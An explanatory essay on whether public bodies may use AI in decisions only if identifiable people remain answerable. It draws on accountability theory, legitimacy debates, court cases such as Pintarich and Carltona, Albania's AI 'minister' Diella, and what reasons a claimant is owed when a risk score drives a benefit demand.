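# Democratic Accountability and Human Responsibility for AI Decisions in Public Institutions

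## What is the argument for keeping people responsible for public decisions?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence to select tax returns for audit, score families for child-protection checks, sort visa applications and draft letters to people on benefits. Democratic accountability for such decisions concerns who answers for them, to whom, and what power exists to correct them. A widely held view in political theory and public law is that a government may use AI in this way only if identifiable people, answerable to the public, remain responsible for the decisions. Defenders of this view mean it to hold even for a system that decides better than the officials it assists or replaces, so it is much harder to defend than a complaint about faulty software.

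### What it means to answer for a decision

In a hypothetical case, a woman who works irregular hours receives a housing benefit. Her employer pays her two months' wages together, and she declares both months correctly. A system that compares payroll records with claimants' declarations still flags her file as a probable overpayment and proposes recovering 3,200 euros. An official opens the file, sees the flag and the sum, and confirms both. The woman then gets a letter saying the agency will deduct the money from her future payments unless she repays it within thirty days.

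*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or anyone else entitled to an explanation. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many scholars of public administration have since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good in government. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies it to algorithms and divides the process into information, explanation and consequences.

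Information means that the agency tells the claimant, and any body she complains to, that a system flagged her, which records it compared, and which official confirmed the demand under which rule. A letter that gives only the sum does not meet this requirement. Explanation means that someone also says why a double wage payment counted as undeclared income, and then takes questions about the answer. Busuioc points out that when an algorithm informs a human decision, this includes explaining both how the system reached its output and what part that output played in what the official then did. An official who can report only that the system raised a flag has not explained either of these.

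Consequences can apply to the decision, as when the agency cancels the debt and refunds what it took, or to the people behind it, up to a minister's resignation. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because without it an official is only providing information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen cannot order an agency to do anything, but they can expose mismanagement, and parliament can use their findings to press the minister. By the same definition, publishing the system's code would not make the agency accountable, because publication does not require anyone to answer to a forum. Consulting claimants' groups before the launch would not make it accountable either, because accountability concerns past conduct.

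Several forums may review the same letter. A tribunal will ask whether the demand was lawful, an auditor whether the flags bring in more money than they cost, and a parliamentary committee whether the policy makes sense. They apply different standards and can reach different verdicts, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The claimant is also a forum, though a weak one. She can ask for an explanation, but only the agency or a tribunal can cancel the debt.

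### The right to decide

Even if the system had been correct that the claimant owed the money, its accuracy would not have given the agency the right to collect it. A neighbour could have calculated the same sum and would still have no right to collect it, so any right the agency has must come from something else.

Legitimacy is the agency's moral right to exercise this power over the claimant, and perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it has that right. Accuracy is whether the sum is correct, and fairness is whether the system treats claimants in similar positions alike. An agency can do well on any one of these four and badly on the others.

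Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, found that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with other things. Some treat it as whatever the public believes it to be, while others derive it from accuracy, efficiency, fairness or expertise. One of their examples is the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron's argument that agencies undercut their claim to delegated power when they adopt error-prone systems that their own staff do not understand. Stone and Mittelstadt read this as a complaint about how an agency uses its power. It leaves open why the agency should hold that power in the first place, and it suggests that an expert agency with accurate software would become legitimate just by being good at the job. They point out that being far better than your friend at managing your friend's money does not give you the right to manage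 it.

Stone and Mittelstadt's evidence is a close reading of a handful of works rather than a count, and they concede that it is often unclear whether a writer has confused belief with right or has chosen to study belief. The distinction holds either way. Belief can be badly mistaken, as it was when Volkswagen and Enron enjoyed good reputations before their misconduct came out. They expect belief to be an even poorer guide with automated systems, because people stop questioning services they use every day and because software seems objective.

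Accuracy can still affect whether an agency had the right to act. If parliament gave the agency power to recover only real overpayments, the agency had no right to demand money the claimant never owed. A good result can also excuse using power without the right to it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa, which were worth enforcing although the regime was illegitimate. Some philosophers reject the separation between rightful power and good results, and say that power is rightful when it achieves better results than any workable alternative. Under this view, called instrumentalism, the claimant's case should go to whichever decision-maker gets the most cases right. Instrumentalism is the main rival of the view that people must stay responsible.

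### From voters to the official at the desk

In a parliamentary democracy, the agency gets its authority through a chain of delegation. Voters delegate power to their representatives, who delegate most executive powers to ministers, who delegate a large part of theirs to civil servants and semi-independent agencies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction: officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and, at elections, representatives to voters. Bovens observes that everyone in the middle of the chain both gives and receives accounts. The claimant is at both ends, since she votes for the parliament that passed the benefit law and later receives the agency's letter.

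Philosophers disagree about why such a chain should confer a right to decide. In *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, the journal version of their paper, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that democratic authorisation is a more promising basis for automated systems than individual consent or reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept.

The chain would be easy to follow if officials only applied rules. The German sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy in roughly those terms in the early twentieth century. In his account, trained officials worked under supervision from written files and applied general rules regardless of whom they were dealing with. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He described people who constantly had to make choices, because the rules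 could not foresee every situation and there were too many cases to give each proper attention. Their actions together made up the policy that citizens actually received.

The official with the claimant's file may be able to waive the debt, spread it over several years, or accept a double payslip as an explanation. This freedom to choose between lawful outcomes is called discretion, and without it a general statute would suit many people's circumstances poorly. Parliament sees this part of the chain least, because its members don't vote on individual decisions such as this claimant's waiver.

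### What the software changes

Software can give new people influence over public decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold for assessing criminal defendants. Once judges consulted the score in deciding whom to hold before trial, the company had some influence over detention that no public process had given it. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a new relation of power like this needs its own justification. They are responding to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks it does not, because the courts were already coercing people before they used the software.

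In decision support, a system scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, and a person formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without anyone considering the case. The law and most of the policy debate use this distinction, but it gives little information about how a system works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts systems by what they allow officials, auditors and citizens to do.

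Programmers write the rules in fixed-rule software such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine eligibility for public benefits. Discretion moves from front-desk staff to the people who turn the statute into code, and a coding mistake recurs in every case the faulty rule covers. If one line of code treats all pay received in a month as earned in that month, then every claimant whose employer pays late gets a letter. An expert can at least read that line, but thousands of interacting rules may be too many for anyone to keep in mind.

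A learned scoring model derives its rules from past records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to rate families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, so an auditor can look up which facts raise a score. By contrast, even specialists cannot usefully inspect what deep neural networks and some other models have learned, so auditors have to test them from outside by observing how they behave. If a learned model had flagged the claimant, nobody would have written the rule it used. It would have flagged her because files like hers had often ended in repayment.

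Language models can summarise a claimant's file for an official or draft the letter. An outside company has usually trained them on a vast range of text, and they can be given new tasks through plain instructions. An agency can therefore adopt one with few engineers of its own, but it has correspondingly little control over how the model behaves. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Language models also write fluent justifications, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these may not match the real basis of an output. A claimant could receive a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with why the system flagged her.

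Agents are systems, now mostly built on language models, that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. An agent could, for example, query the payroll register, calculate the debt, send the letter and start the deductions. Checking a single output afterwards is then of limited use, so somebody has to be able to watch the process and stop it while it runs. Rystrøm and colleagues describe agents in government as still in their infancy. Their early example is Estonia's Bürokratt, a government chatbot that is gaining the ability to query public databases.

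Evidence about one kind of AI system may be weak evidence about another. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration and found that many did not specify which kind they had studied, or drew broader conclusions than evidence about that kind could support.

### How far governments have gone

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, used AI in at least one area of government. Twenty-seven used it in public services and 13 in policymaking. Fifteen used generative AI, which produces text or images, to write reports or summaries that would inform decisions. The figures cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out Germany and the United States, so they probably understate present use. Controls were much less common. Eleven countries audited AI already in use, eight gave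 citizens a way to comment or complain, and six kept an open register of algorithms. Fewer than one in five of 135 countries require public bodies to disclose their own algorithmic systems, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). In most of the world, then, the claimant might never learn that a system had flagged her, and her attempt to hold anyone to account would stall at the information phase.

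The US federal inventory of AI uses for 2025 lists more than 3,600 at 41 agencies, 69 per cent more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's entries support service delivery and benefits processing. The total includes plans, pilots and retired systems but omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Part of the growth comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributes NASA's jump from 18 entries to 425 to a change in what the agency reports. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number of uses deployed or in pilot at 1,818.

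Agencies marked 445 uses as "high-impact", which requires them to test and monitor the systems and offer appeals. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management. The label applies only where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that she finds this extremely narrow. An agency could say that the principal basis for the claimant's repayment demand was the official's confirmation, even if the official gave it little thought.

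Busuioc wrote in 2020 that algorithms in the public sector most commonly informed human decisions and seldom made final ones. No official figures show that this has reversed, but the inventories could hardly show it because they count systems rather than decisions. Informing a decision can now involve far more than providing a score. By the end of 2025, more than three quarters of the large US agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to a senior budget official quoted by FedScoop. An official may now read a summary written by a model, send out reasons the model drafted, and still count as the person who decided.

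Some governments intend to go further. The United Arab Emirates, whose government is not elected, announced a plan in April 2026 to move half of its government sectors and services within two years to AI agents that decide and act autonomously, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In the United States, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staffing cuts, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs took the opposite position on benefits in July, saying that AI would not replace the people who process claims, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. A member of Congress, however, relayed complaints from staff that the department's claims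 technology was producing incorrect information.

Another of Busuioc's reasons for treating only humans as the accountable actors was that algorithms had no consciousness and there had been little visible progress towards human-level AI. An argument for human responsibility that depends on this lack of progress weakens as models improve, so it needs a firmer basis.

### The argument in four premises

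Put as strongly as its defenders would want, the argument runs:

1. Those who hold public power must have the public's authorisation, normally through elections and the laws that elected bodies pass.

2. They must give reasons for their decisions that other people can check.

3. They must answer for the results to a forum that can question them, judge them and make the judgement count.

4. Only people with real control over a decision can do all of this.

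Conclusion: a public body may legitimately use AI in its decisions only if identifiable people with real control remain responsible for them.

The argument can apply to an excellent system as well as a poor one because none of its premises mentions accuracy. The demands for authorisation, reasons and answerability applied to officials long before computers, but the premise about control adds something new. Under that premise, the arrangement in the claimant's case is unacceptable if the official who confirmed the demand had two minutes per file and no power to reject a flag, even though a person was formally in charge. Yet the premise does not obviously rule out automated decisions. A senior official who approved the rule, can see what it does to claimants and can reverse its results might answer for ten thousand letters without having read any of them.

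Every premise has serious opponents. Instrumentalists deny that authorisation matters when a better decision-maker is available. Sceptics about reason-giving reply that officials often misdescribe their own motives, so it would be odd to hold a machine to a standard people do not meet. Where dozens of civil servants and contractors each had a small part in a harmful system, it can seem unfair to make any one of them answer for the result, and some would rather hold the institution liable. Experiments cast doubt on how much control human reviewers have, and it is an open question whether only a person could ever have enough.

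## Where does an official's right to decide come from, and could a machine hold it?

Even if the agency in the housing-benefit case replaced its software with a system that never mistook a late wage payment for undeclared income, accuracy alone would not give the agency the right to collect the money. Under the argument's first premise, that right has to come from the public's authorisation. Whether a machine could hold the right depends on why the public's authorisation matters.

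### Why competence may not be enough

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. He thinks power must normally meet three standards to be morally permissible.

Substantive justification concerns what power is used for, such as recovering overpaid benefits so that there is money for other claimants. Procedural legitimacy concerns how the agency pursues those goals. It must stay within limits, follow rules that claimants can know in advance, treat like cases alike and let people see the evidence against them. Citizens must also be able to challenge and ultimately replace those in charge. Proper authority concerns who uses the power, since they must have a right to it. Lazar's terms can mislead because Stone and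 Mittelstadt, like many other writers, use "legitimacy" for the moral right that he calls authority.

The improved benefit system could have good ends and, with a working appeals tribunal, meet most of the procedural demands. Lazar would still ask who authorised it. He denies that competence gives someone the right to exercise power, even when combined with good procedure. In his view, using power well gives a person a strong claim to authority, but the political community still has to license them.

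He traces the value of authorisation to social equality and collective self-determination. If an official can cut a claimant's income and she has no such power over the official, the two do not relate as equals. If the official has that power only because she and her fellow citizens granted it, this restores some of the equality between them. Roles, incentives, institutions and shared attitudes, most of which nobody designed, shape what people can do and even what they want. A community is self-determining to the extent that it is not simply subject to these influences, and people who hold power over it without its permission make that harder.

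Both of these values concern relations among people, which complicates the idea of authorising a machine. If the claimant has social superiors, they are the people who choose the software's goals and can alter it or switch it off. Lazar notes that, with the COMPAS risk score, Northpointe's chief executive could affect bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness over another. A vote to authorise "the system" would do little about that power unless it also covered the people who control the system.

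Lazar allows exceptions when properly authorised people are set on a deeply wrong course, because stopping them may then matter more than having the authority to do so. An instrumentalist could argue that a large enough gap in quality between machines and officials has the same moral weight. Lazar reserves the exception for overwhelming cases, and fewer mistakes in benefit letters would hardly qualify, though fewer deaths from misallocated medical care might. His argument also carries little weight for someone who values equality between citizens only for its effects. For everyone else, it explains how a correct decision can still wrong the person who receives it. Lazar also argues that citizens must be able to see for themselves that officials meet these standards, a requirement he calls publicity.

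### Acting in citizens' name

Authorisation alone may be too easy to obtain to establish a right to decide. A government can authorise a company to run its welfare offices by signing a contract, but Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher, argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that such an arrangement can still be illegitimate. She follows Immanuel Kant in worrying about one person imposing a private judgement on another, however well-meant. Public institutions are supposed to replace private judgements with decisions made in the name of all citizens. But no contract can fully settle in advance whether someone has looked hard enough for work, so when a contractor's employee decides, the claimant is subject to a private judgement. Cordelli thinks civil servants can avoid this problem if they work within the right institutions and share a suitable professional ethos.

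In *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, Vredenburgh (2022) replies that ordinary bureaucracy has much the same problem, because bureaucrats make policy as well as apply it. Citizens under that policy would be ruling themselves only if the bureaucracy became more democratic, which would go against the reasons for having one. She also denies that civil servants and contractors differ starkly in what she calls free purposiveness, roughly their freedom to act on purposes of their own. She attributes more of it to civil servants than Cordelli does, and less to contractors.

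Vredenburgh's reply weakens an argument against machines, which compares them with an official who only carries out the public's will. The welfare workers and police officers Lipsky studied constantly made judgements of their own. If they could still act in citizens' name, then acting in someone's name can't mean using no judgement. If it did, fixed-rule software would be a better public servant than any person.

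*A Public Conception of Political Authority*, by the legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, offers one account of what it means to decide in someone's name. Parents, employers and lifeguards decide for the people under their authority, but a political authority has to decide in the name of its subjects, so that its rules reflect the citizens' own perspective and the citizens share responsibility for them. Dorfman and Harel illustrate the difference with the book of Exodus, in which, on the traditional reading, the Israelites promise to obey God's laws before hearing them. The laws were presumably just, the people consented, and each may have had an equal say. Dorfman and Harel still consider the arrangement tyrannical, because God made the laws for the Israelites and not in their name.

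A benefit system with superhuman wisdom would be open to the same complaint. Yet Dorfman and Harel's test excludes machines less clearly than the Exodus example suggests. They hold that representation does not require voting and sometimes means interpreting people's wider outlook in a way that departs from what those people say they want. A system trained on a vast record of a community's arguments might interpret that outlook better than a minister could. But Dorfman and Harel add that reflecting citizens' perspective is necessary but not sufficient, and that effective mechanisms of representation must also be available. This leaves room to argue that predicting people differs from representing them, just as knowing exactly how a friend would vote does not entitle someone to cast the friend's ballot.

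Philosophers have begun to discuss the question directly. Isaac Taylor's staff profile at Stockholm University lists his 2025 article "Representative Robots: Can AI Systems Act in Our Name?" and describes his research into how AI might undermine responsibility and democratic government. Unlike the friend, a proxy voter has a mandate, which the voter gives and can withdraw. A capable AI agent can already follow a written mandate, but it is much less clear that citizens could withdraw one from a machine except through the people who operate it.

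### How courts connect an official's act to the voters

German constitutional law states this idea most literally. Article 20 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, derives all state authority from the people, and the Federal Constitutional Court takes this to require an unbroken chain of democratic legitimation between the people and whoever exercises state power. In a 1995 ruling on staff representation in Schleswig-Holstein, the court described two main parts of the chain. The personal part is the series of appointments that connects each official, through ministers and parliament, to the voters. The substantive part is the statutes and instructions that tie what officials do to what parliament and government have decided. Strength in one part can make up for some weakness in the other, as long as the overall level of legitimation is high enough for the decision at stake.

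Software affects the two parts differently. A fixed-rule program follows its instructions more consistently than any civil servant, so the link through content can be very strong, provided the programmers have understood the statute. The link is weaker with a learned model, since nobody wrote the rule it applies. Neither kind of system is appointed through a chain that leads back to the voters, so the personal link has to pass through whoever put the system into use and can withdraw it. Since 2017, Germany's general statute on administrative procedure has permitted fully automated decisions only where another law allows them and the official would have had no discretion.

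British courts trace an official's right to decide back to the minister. During the Second World War, an official requisitioned a food factory under a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The owners, Carltona Ltd, objected that the head of the department had never personally considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and would also have to answer for leaving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

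This Carltona principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made a detention order that the law required the Secretary of State to consider personally. The principle made sense in a department where a minister could send for the official who had dealt with a file and ask what had happened. That weakens the argument a lawyer might make for extending it to software and treating a program's output as the minister's decision.

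In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered whether a letter from the tax office was a decision. The letter, sent in December 2014, told Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt, including interest, by paying about 839,000 Australian dollars by the end of January. He paid, but the office then demanded more interest. It explained that an officer had entered details into a template, which produced the letter, and that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest. Two of the three judges accepted this. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, so the letter was not a decision.

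Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their work. He also thought an agency that had issued something in the form of a decision should not be able to disown it because of what its officer had or hadn't been thinking.

The majority's view fits the belief that only people can exercise public power. But it left the taxpayer to bear the consequences of the missing human decision, while the agency that had sent the letter escaped its own mistake. The rule could also cause trouble for people who receive automated demands, because Australia's main statute on judicial review lets them challenge "decisions", and an automated demand might not count as one. Kerr's approach holds the agency to what it sends out, whoever or whatever composed it. This is better for accountability. It also doesn't require pretending that the computer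 had authority, because the agency had the authority and is answerable for how its letters go out.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Diella had begun in January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prime Minister Edi Rama then presented it as a minister who would help clean up public purchasing. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes his promise of tenders that would be "100% incorruptible".

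Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the formal appointments as creating a virtual ministry led by Diella. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) sets out the contested wording, which comes from two presidential decrees of 12 and 15 September appointing the prime minister and the cabinet. That wording only gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister. DW noted that the list of 16 cabinet members did not include a separate entry for Diella.

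The decrees therefore made a human being answerable, and Rama relied on this himself. On 18 September he played a video of the avatar in parliament, during a session meant for examining the government's programme. He justified giving it the floor by saying that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the avatar was scripted to say that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members shouted and banged their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

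There is little sign that Diella has decided anything. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes it as still a chatbot in February 2026. In August the government promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister also described the use of AI in procurement as a goal for a later year. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, Rama announced a second avatar, Gjoni, on 17 November 2026 and said the two would one day have far more command of the process. He said losing bidders would then be able to check the record page by page.

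Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the contested wording. They argued that the president had invented a ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provided for, bypassing the rules on appointing ministers. A majority of the judges rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement, in which the judges called the matter new and said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or alter the constitutional order of responsibility and accountability.

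They then explained that they could not review the decrees in the abstract because the wording applied only to one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule. The members of parliament could not bring a dispute between branches of government because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The rules on who may become a minister did not apply either, since the court found no office-holder to apply them to. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that in the full reasons, published in November, the court called the virtual minister a program without legal capacity that also lacked the organisation, property and legal responsibility of a ministry. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

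The ruling has less practical effect than its language suggests. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees remain in force. The court was also not reviewing a tender. Treating Diella as a tool exempts it from the checks on ministers, such as the ban on holding incompatible posts. This hardly matters while Diella only answers questions from the public. If it starts to rank bids, the people who configure it will have to face equivalent checks.

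Prosecutors are already investigating some of those people. The National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, also runs state IT systems and the related purchasing. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior officials of the agency under measures that included house arrest. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged its director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. IntelliNews reported that none of the accused had been indicted and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. But if the allegations are true, the agency in charge of a supposedly incorruptible minister was rigging contracts.

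Even a complaint about the avatar's appearance had to be made against people and institutions. The actor Anila Bisha says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent. The government denies acting unlawfully. Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, the agency, a private company and Rama, and is seeking a million euros.

### Could a statute authorise a machine?

Albania's decrees did not try to give a machine legal powers, so the court's ruling leaves open whether a parliament could do so by passing a law or, if necessary, amending the constitution. That possibility is the main objection to using authorisation as a reason to keep people in charge. Legislatures give large powers to unelected central banks, regulators and tribunals. If a statute can authorise those bodies, it seems arbitrary to say it could never authorise a machine.

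In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that agencies could use machine learning responsibly within existing law. Under US constitutional doctrine, Congress may delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have accepted very loose principles, including an instruction to regulate in the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr argued that machine learning should pass this test easily, because an algorithm needs a mathematically precise objective before it can run. Courts are also suspicious of giving public power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr replied that an algorithm has no interests of its own to serve.

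Their point about precision has held up less well than the rest of their argument. Officials can now give an agent built on a language model an instruction in ordinary words, as vague as any Congress has given a regulator. The agent then has to work out what the public interest requires, a kind of judgement that a precise objective was supposed to settle beforehand. Much of their reassurance also depended on people choosing the objective, testing the system and deciding whether to keep using it.

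If authorisation is the only test, the objection largely succeeds. A majority can vote for a statute that names a machine as easily as for one that names a commission, and the community would then have licensed the arrangement, as Lazar requires. The objection is weaker when the delegated power is the power to make law, because a parliament that handed this over would lose its means of correcting the machine. Eva Erman, a political scientist interviewed for IFFS's *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, finds it very hard to see how AI could legislate legitimately, and suspects that administrative decisions may have to meet different criteria. She also insists that a human somewhere in the chain must be accountable when a decision is wrong.

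Her last point applies to agencies too, and the comparison with them supports the objection less than it first seems. When a legislature creates a regulator, it also creates posts. The people who fill them need certain qualifications and must declare conflicts of interest, a committee can summon them, and a minister or parliament can usually remove them for misconduct. A statute that named only a machine would grant power without giving it to a person whom others could question and replace, and a parliament that disliked the results would have to turn to whoever maintained the system.

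Authorising an official to use a tool is different, because the power stays with the official even if the tool does nearly all the work. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions, but only a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". A claimant can receive a demand that no person has read, but an officer is still legally responsible for the computer that produced it.

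A law can authorise a system only as a tool, yet the system may in effect acquire the office. This happens when the responsible officer cannot find out why the system sends its demands, lacks the power to change its settings, or cannot switch it off without halting payments. Diella, by contrast, has a title but apparently no power. A parliament that wants to authorise only a tool would have to give the responsible officer the legal power to alter or stop the system, and the department would need a workable way to operate without it.

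## What reasons are citizens owed when AI shapes a decision?

Suppose a statute names the officer responsible for the benefit system, the officer can switch it off, and the claimant owes the money. Under the argument's second premise, the agency must still give the claimant reasons that other people can check. If the agency has made a mistake, she needs the reasons to know what to dispute. It is harder to explain why the agency owes her reasons when it is right. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano offers one of the fullest answers, although he was writing mainly about parliaments.

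### Why fair treatment may not be enough

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano starts from the idea that a just society advances the interests of all its members equally. But people disagree about what justice requires. They lead very different lives, misjudge what matters to others, and tend to favour arrangements that suit themselves, often without noticing. If there were no such disagreements or mistakes, a government could treat people as equals without ever showing them that it did.

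Anyone subject to rules made by such people has reason to worry, even if the rule-makers are sincere, because a person's honest idea of equality will probably favour their own interests. Assurances don't help, since a biased ruler would give the same ones. Christiano concludes that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their institutions treat them as equals, as well as in being treated equally. Even a just decision is therefore defective if the people subject to it cannot recognise it as just.

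This requirement, called publicity, is that a person of ordinary abilities who makes a reasonable effort could confirm the equal treatment. It doesn't require everyone to agree with a decision or every document to be open. A court, for example, may close its doors when a child is on trial.

Christiano uses publicity to argue for democracy. Citizens will go on disagreeing about whether the content of a particular tax or benefit law treats them equally, but even those who disagree about nearly everything else can see that they each have an equal vote. He thinks this visible equality gives democratic laws authority, within limits set by basic rights, even over citizens who think the laws are mistaken.

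For some decisions, an instrumentalist could rightly reply that published error rates would reassure people just as well. But somebody has to define an error before anyone can count them, and people disagree and favour their own side on questions such as whether a claimant looked hard enough for work.

### From parliament to the benefits office

Christiano regards the authority of agencies and courts as mainly instrumental, since they exist to carry out the assembly's decisions and to protect public equality. In a 2022 article, Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari used this view to argue for caution, although it seems to favour accurate software. They reasoned that if an agency's authority depends on serving the lawmakers' aims, citizens need some way to tell whether it serves them.

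Under one account, public decisions made with machine learning must meet three conditions. They must serve the ends of the democratic lawmaker, they must rest on reasons that connect those ends to the facts of the case, and the people subject to them must have access to those reasons. A judge who convicts a guilty defendant by tossing a coin fails the second condition, because the verdict is correct but the judge has no reason for it. The third condition rules out careful reasoning under secret laws, since the defendant cannot examine the judge's reasons.

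Beckman and his co-authors add that publicity should also cover the work of officials, because they make policy as well as apply it. If the claimant has an interest in seeing that parliament treats her as an equal when it makes law, she has the same interest when an agency decides the details of that law.

They think machine learning threatens both whether citizens are given reasons and whether they can access them. Police can fine a motorist because they measured her speed, but not because drivers of her model of sports car often speed. A classifier that sorts people by their resemblance to past cases provides the second kind of reason. Access is difficult because neural networks are hard to inspect, researchers do not fully understand why they work, officials and journalists often misunderstand them, their failures can surprise observers, and companies may keep the details secret. Better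 research and contracts could remove some of these obstacles. The worry about statistical reasons would remain, because a person can understand a classifier perfectly and still find that it has only compared her with other people.

The article ends with a less demanding proposal than its three conditions. It accepts machine learning for steps that officials never used to explain, such as matching a driver's face to a licence photograph. It then suggests that legitimacy may not require a reason for every decision. The institution might only need to adopt the system openly, for stated reasons, and send appeals to bodies that give reasons and do not use machine learning. Under this proposal, the claimant might receive a proper reason only after appealing. That is a poor substitute if the agency is already deducting money from her rent support, and many people never appeal, so the original conditions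 suit such decisions better.

### What a claimant can do with a score of 0.82

Suppose the agency uses a machine-learning model to score every file for the risk of overpayment, and the claimant's file scores 0.82. If the model is well calibrated, about 82 of every 100 past files with that score ended in repayment. The agency could cite the score in its letter to her. Or it could cite the rule that no benefit is payable for a month in which a tenant earns more than 2,500 euros, and the fact that the payroll register lists her March earnings as 3,100 euros.

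The letter that states the rule lets her respond in several ways. She can argue that the register has the amount wrong, that half the money was February's wages paid late, or that the statute counts income in the month when someone earns it and the agency has misread it. If she is right on any of these points, the agency's stated reason no longer supports its decision. She can also accept the agency's position on all three and ask the official to use discretion.

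With the score, she can check whether the model used correct information about her. She could also argue that it was badly calibrated or compared her with the wrong people, but she would need data on thousands of other claimants. She cannot refute the score by proving that she declared every payment, because 18 in every 100 similar files were in order, and the score is just as accurate if hers is one of them. If the agency demanded money from 1,000 claimants with this score, it should expect about 180 of the demands to be wrong, and it could not use the score to identify them.

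Even the figure of 82 may make the model look better than it is. Some past claimants will have repaid money they did not owe because contesting the demand was too hard, and the model learned from their files too. Beckman and his colleagues point out a similar flaw in reoffending scores, which measure how closely someone resembles the people the police caught.

The entry in the payroll register depends on what the employer paid her, so if she had earned less, it would probably show less. Her score would have been 0.82 whether or not she had declared her wages. The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, writing about courts in 2012, called this dependence of good evidence on the facts "sensitivity" and used it to explain why courts distrust bare statistics about a group. A sceptic could say that all evidence is statistical in the end, since payroll registers also contain mistakes,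 but this difference in sensitivity would remain.

The agency can still use scores to choose which files an official opens first. A score of 0.82 is a good reason to look at a file, but not to demand 3,200 euros from someone before anyone has looked at it.

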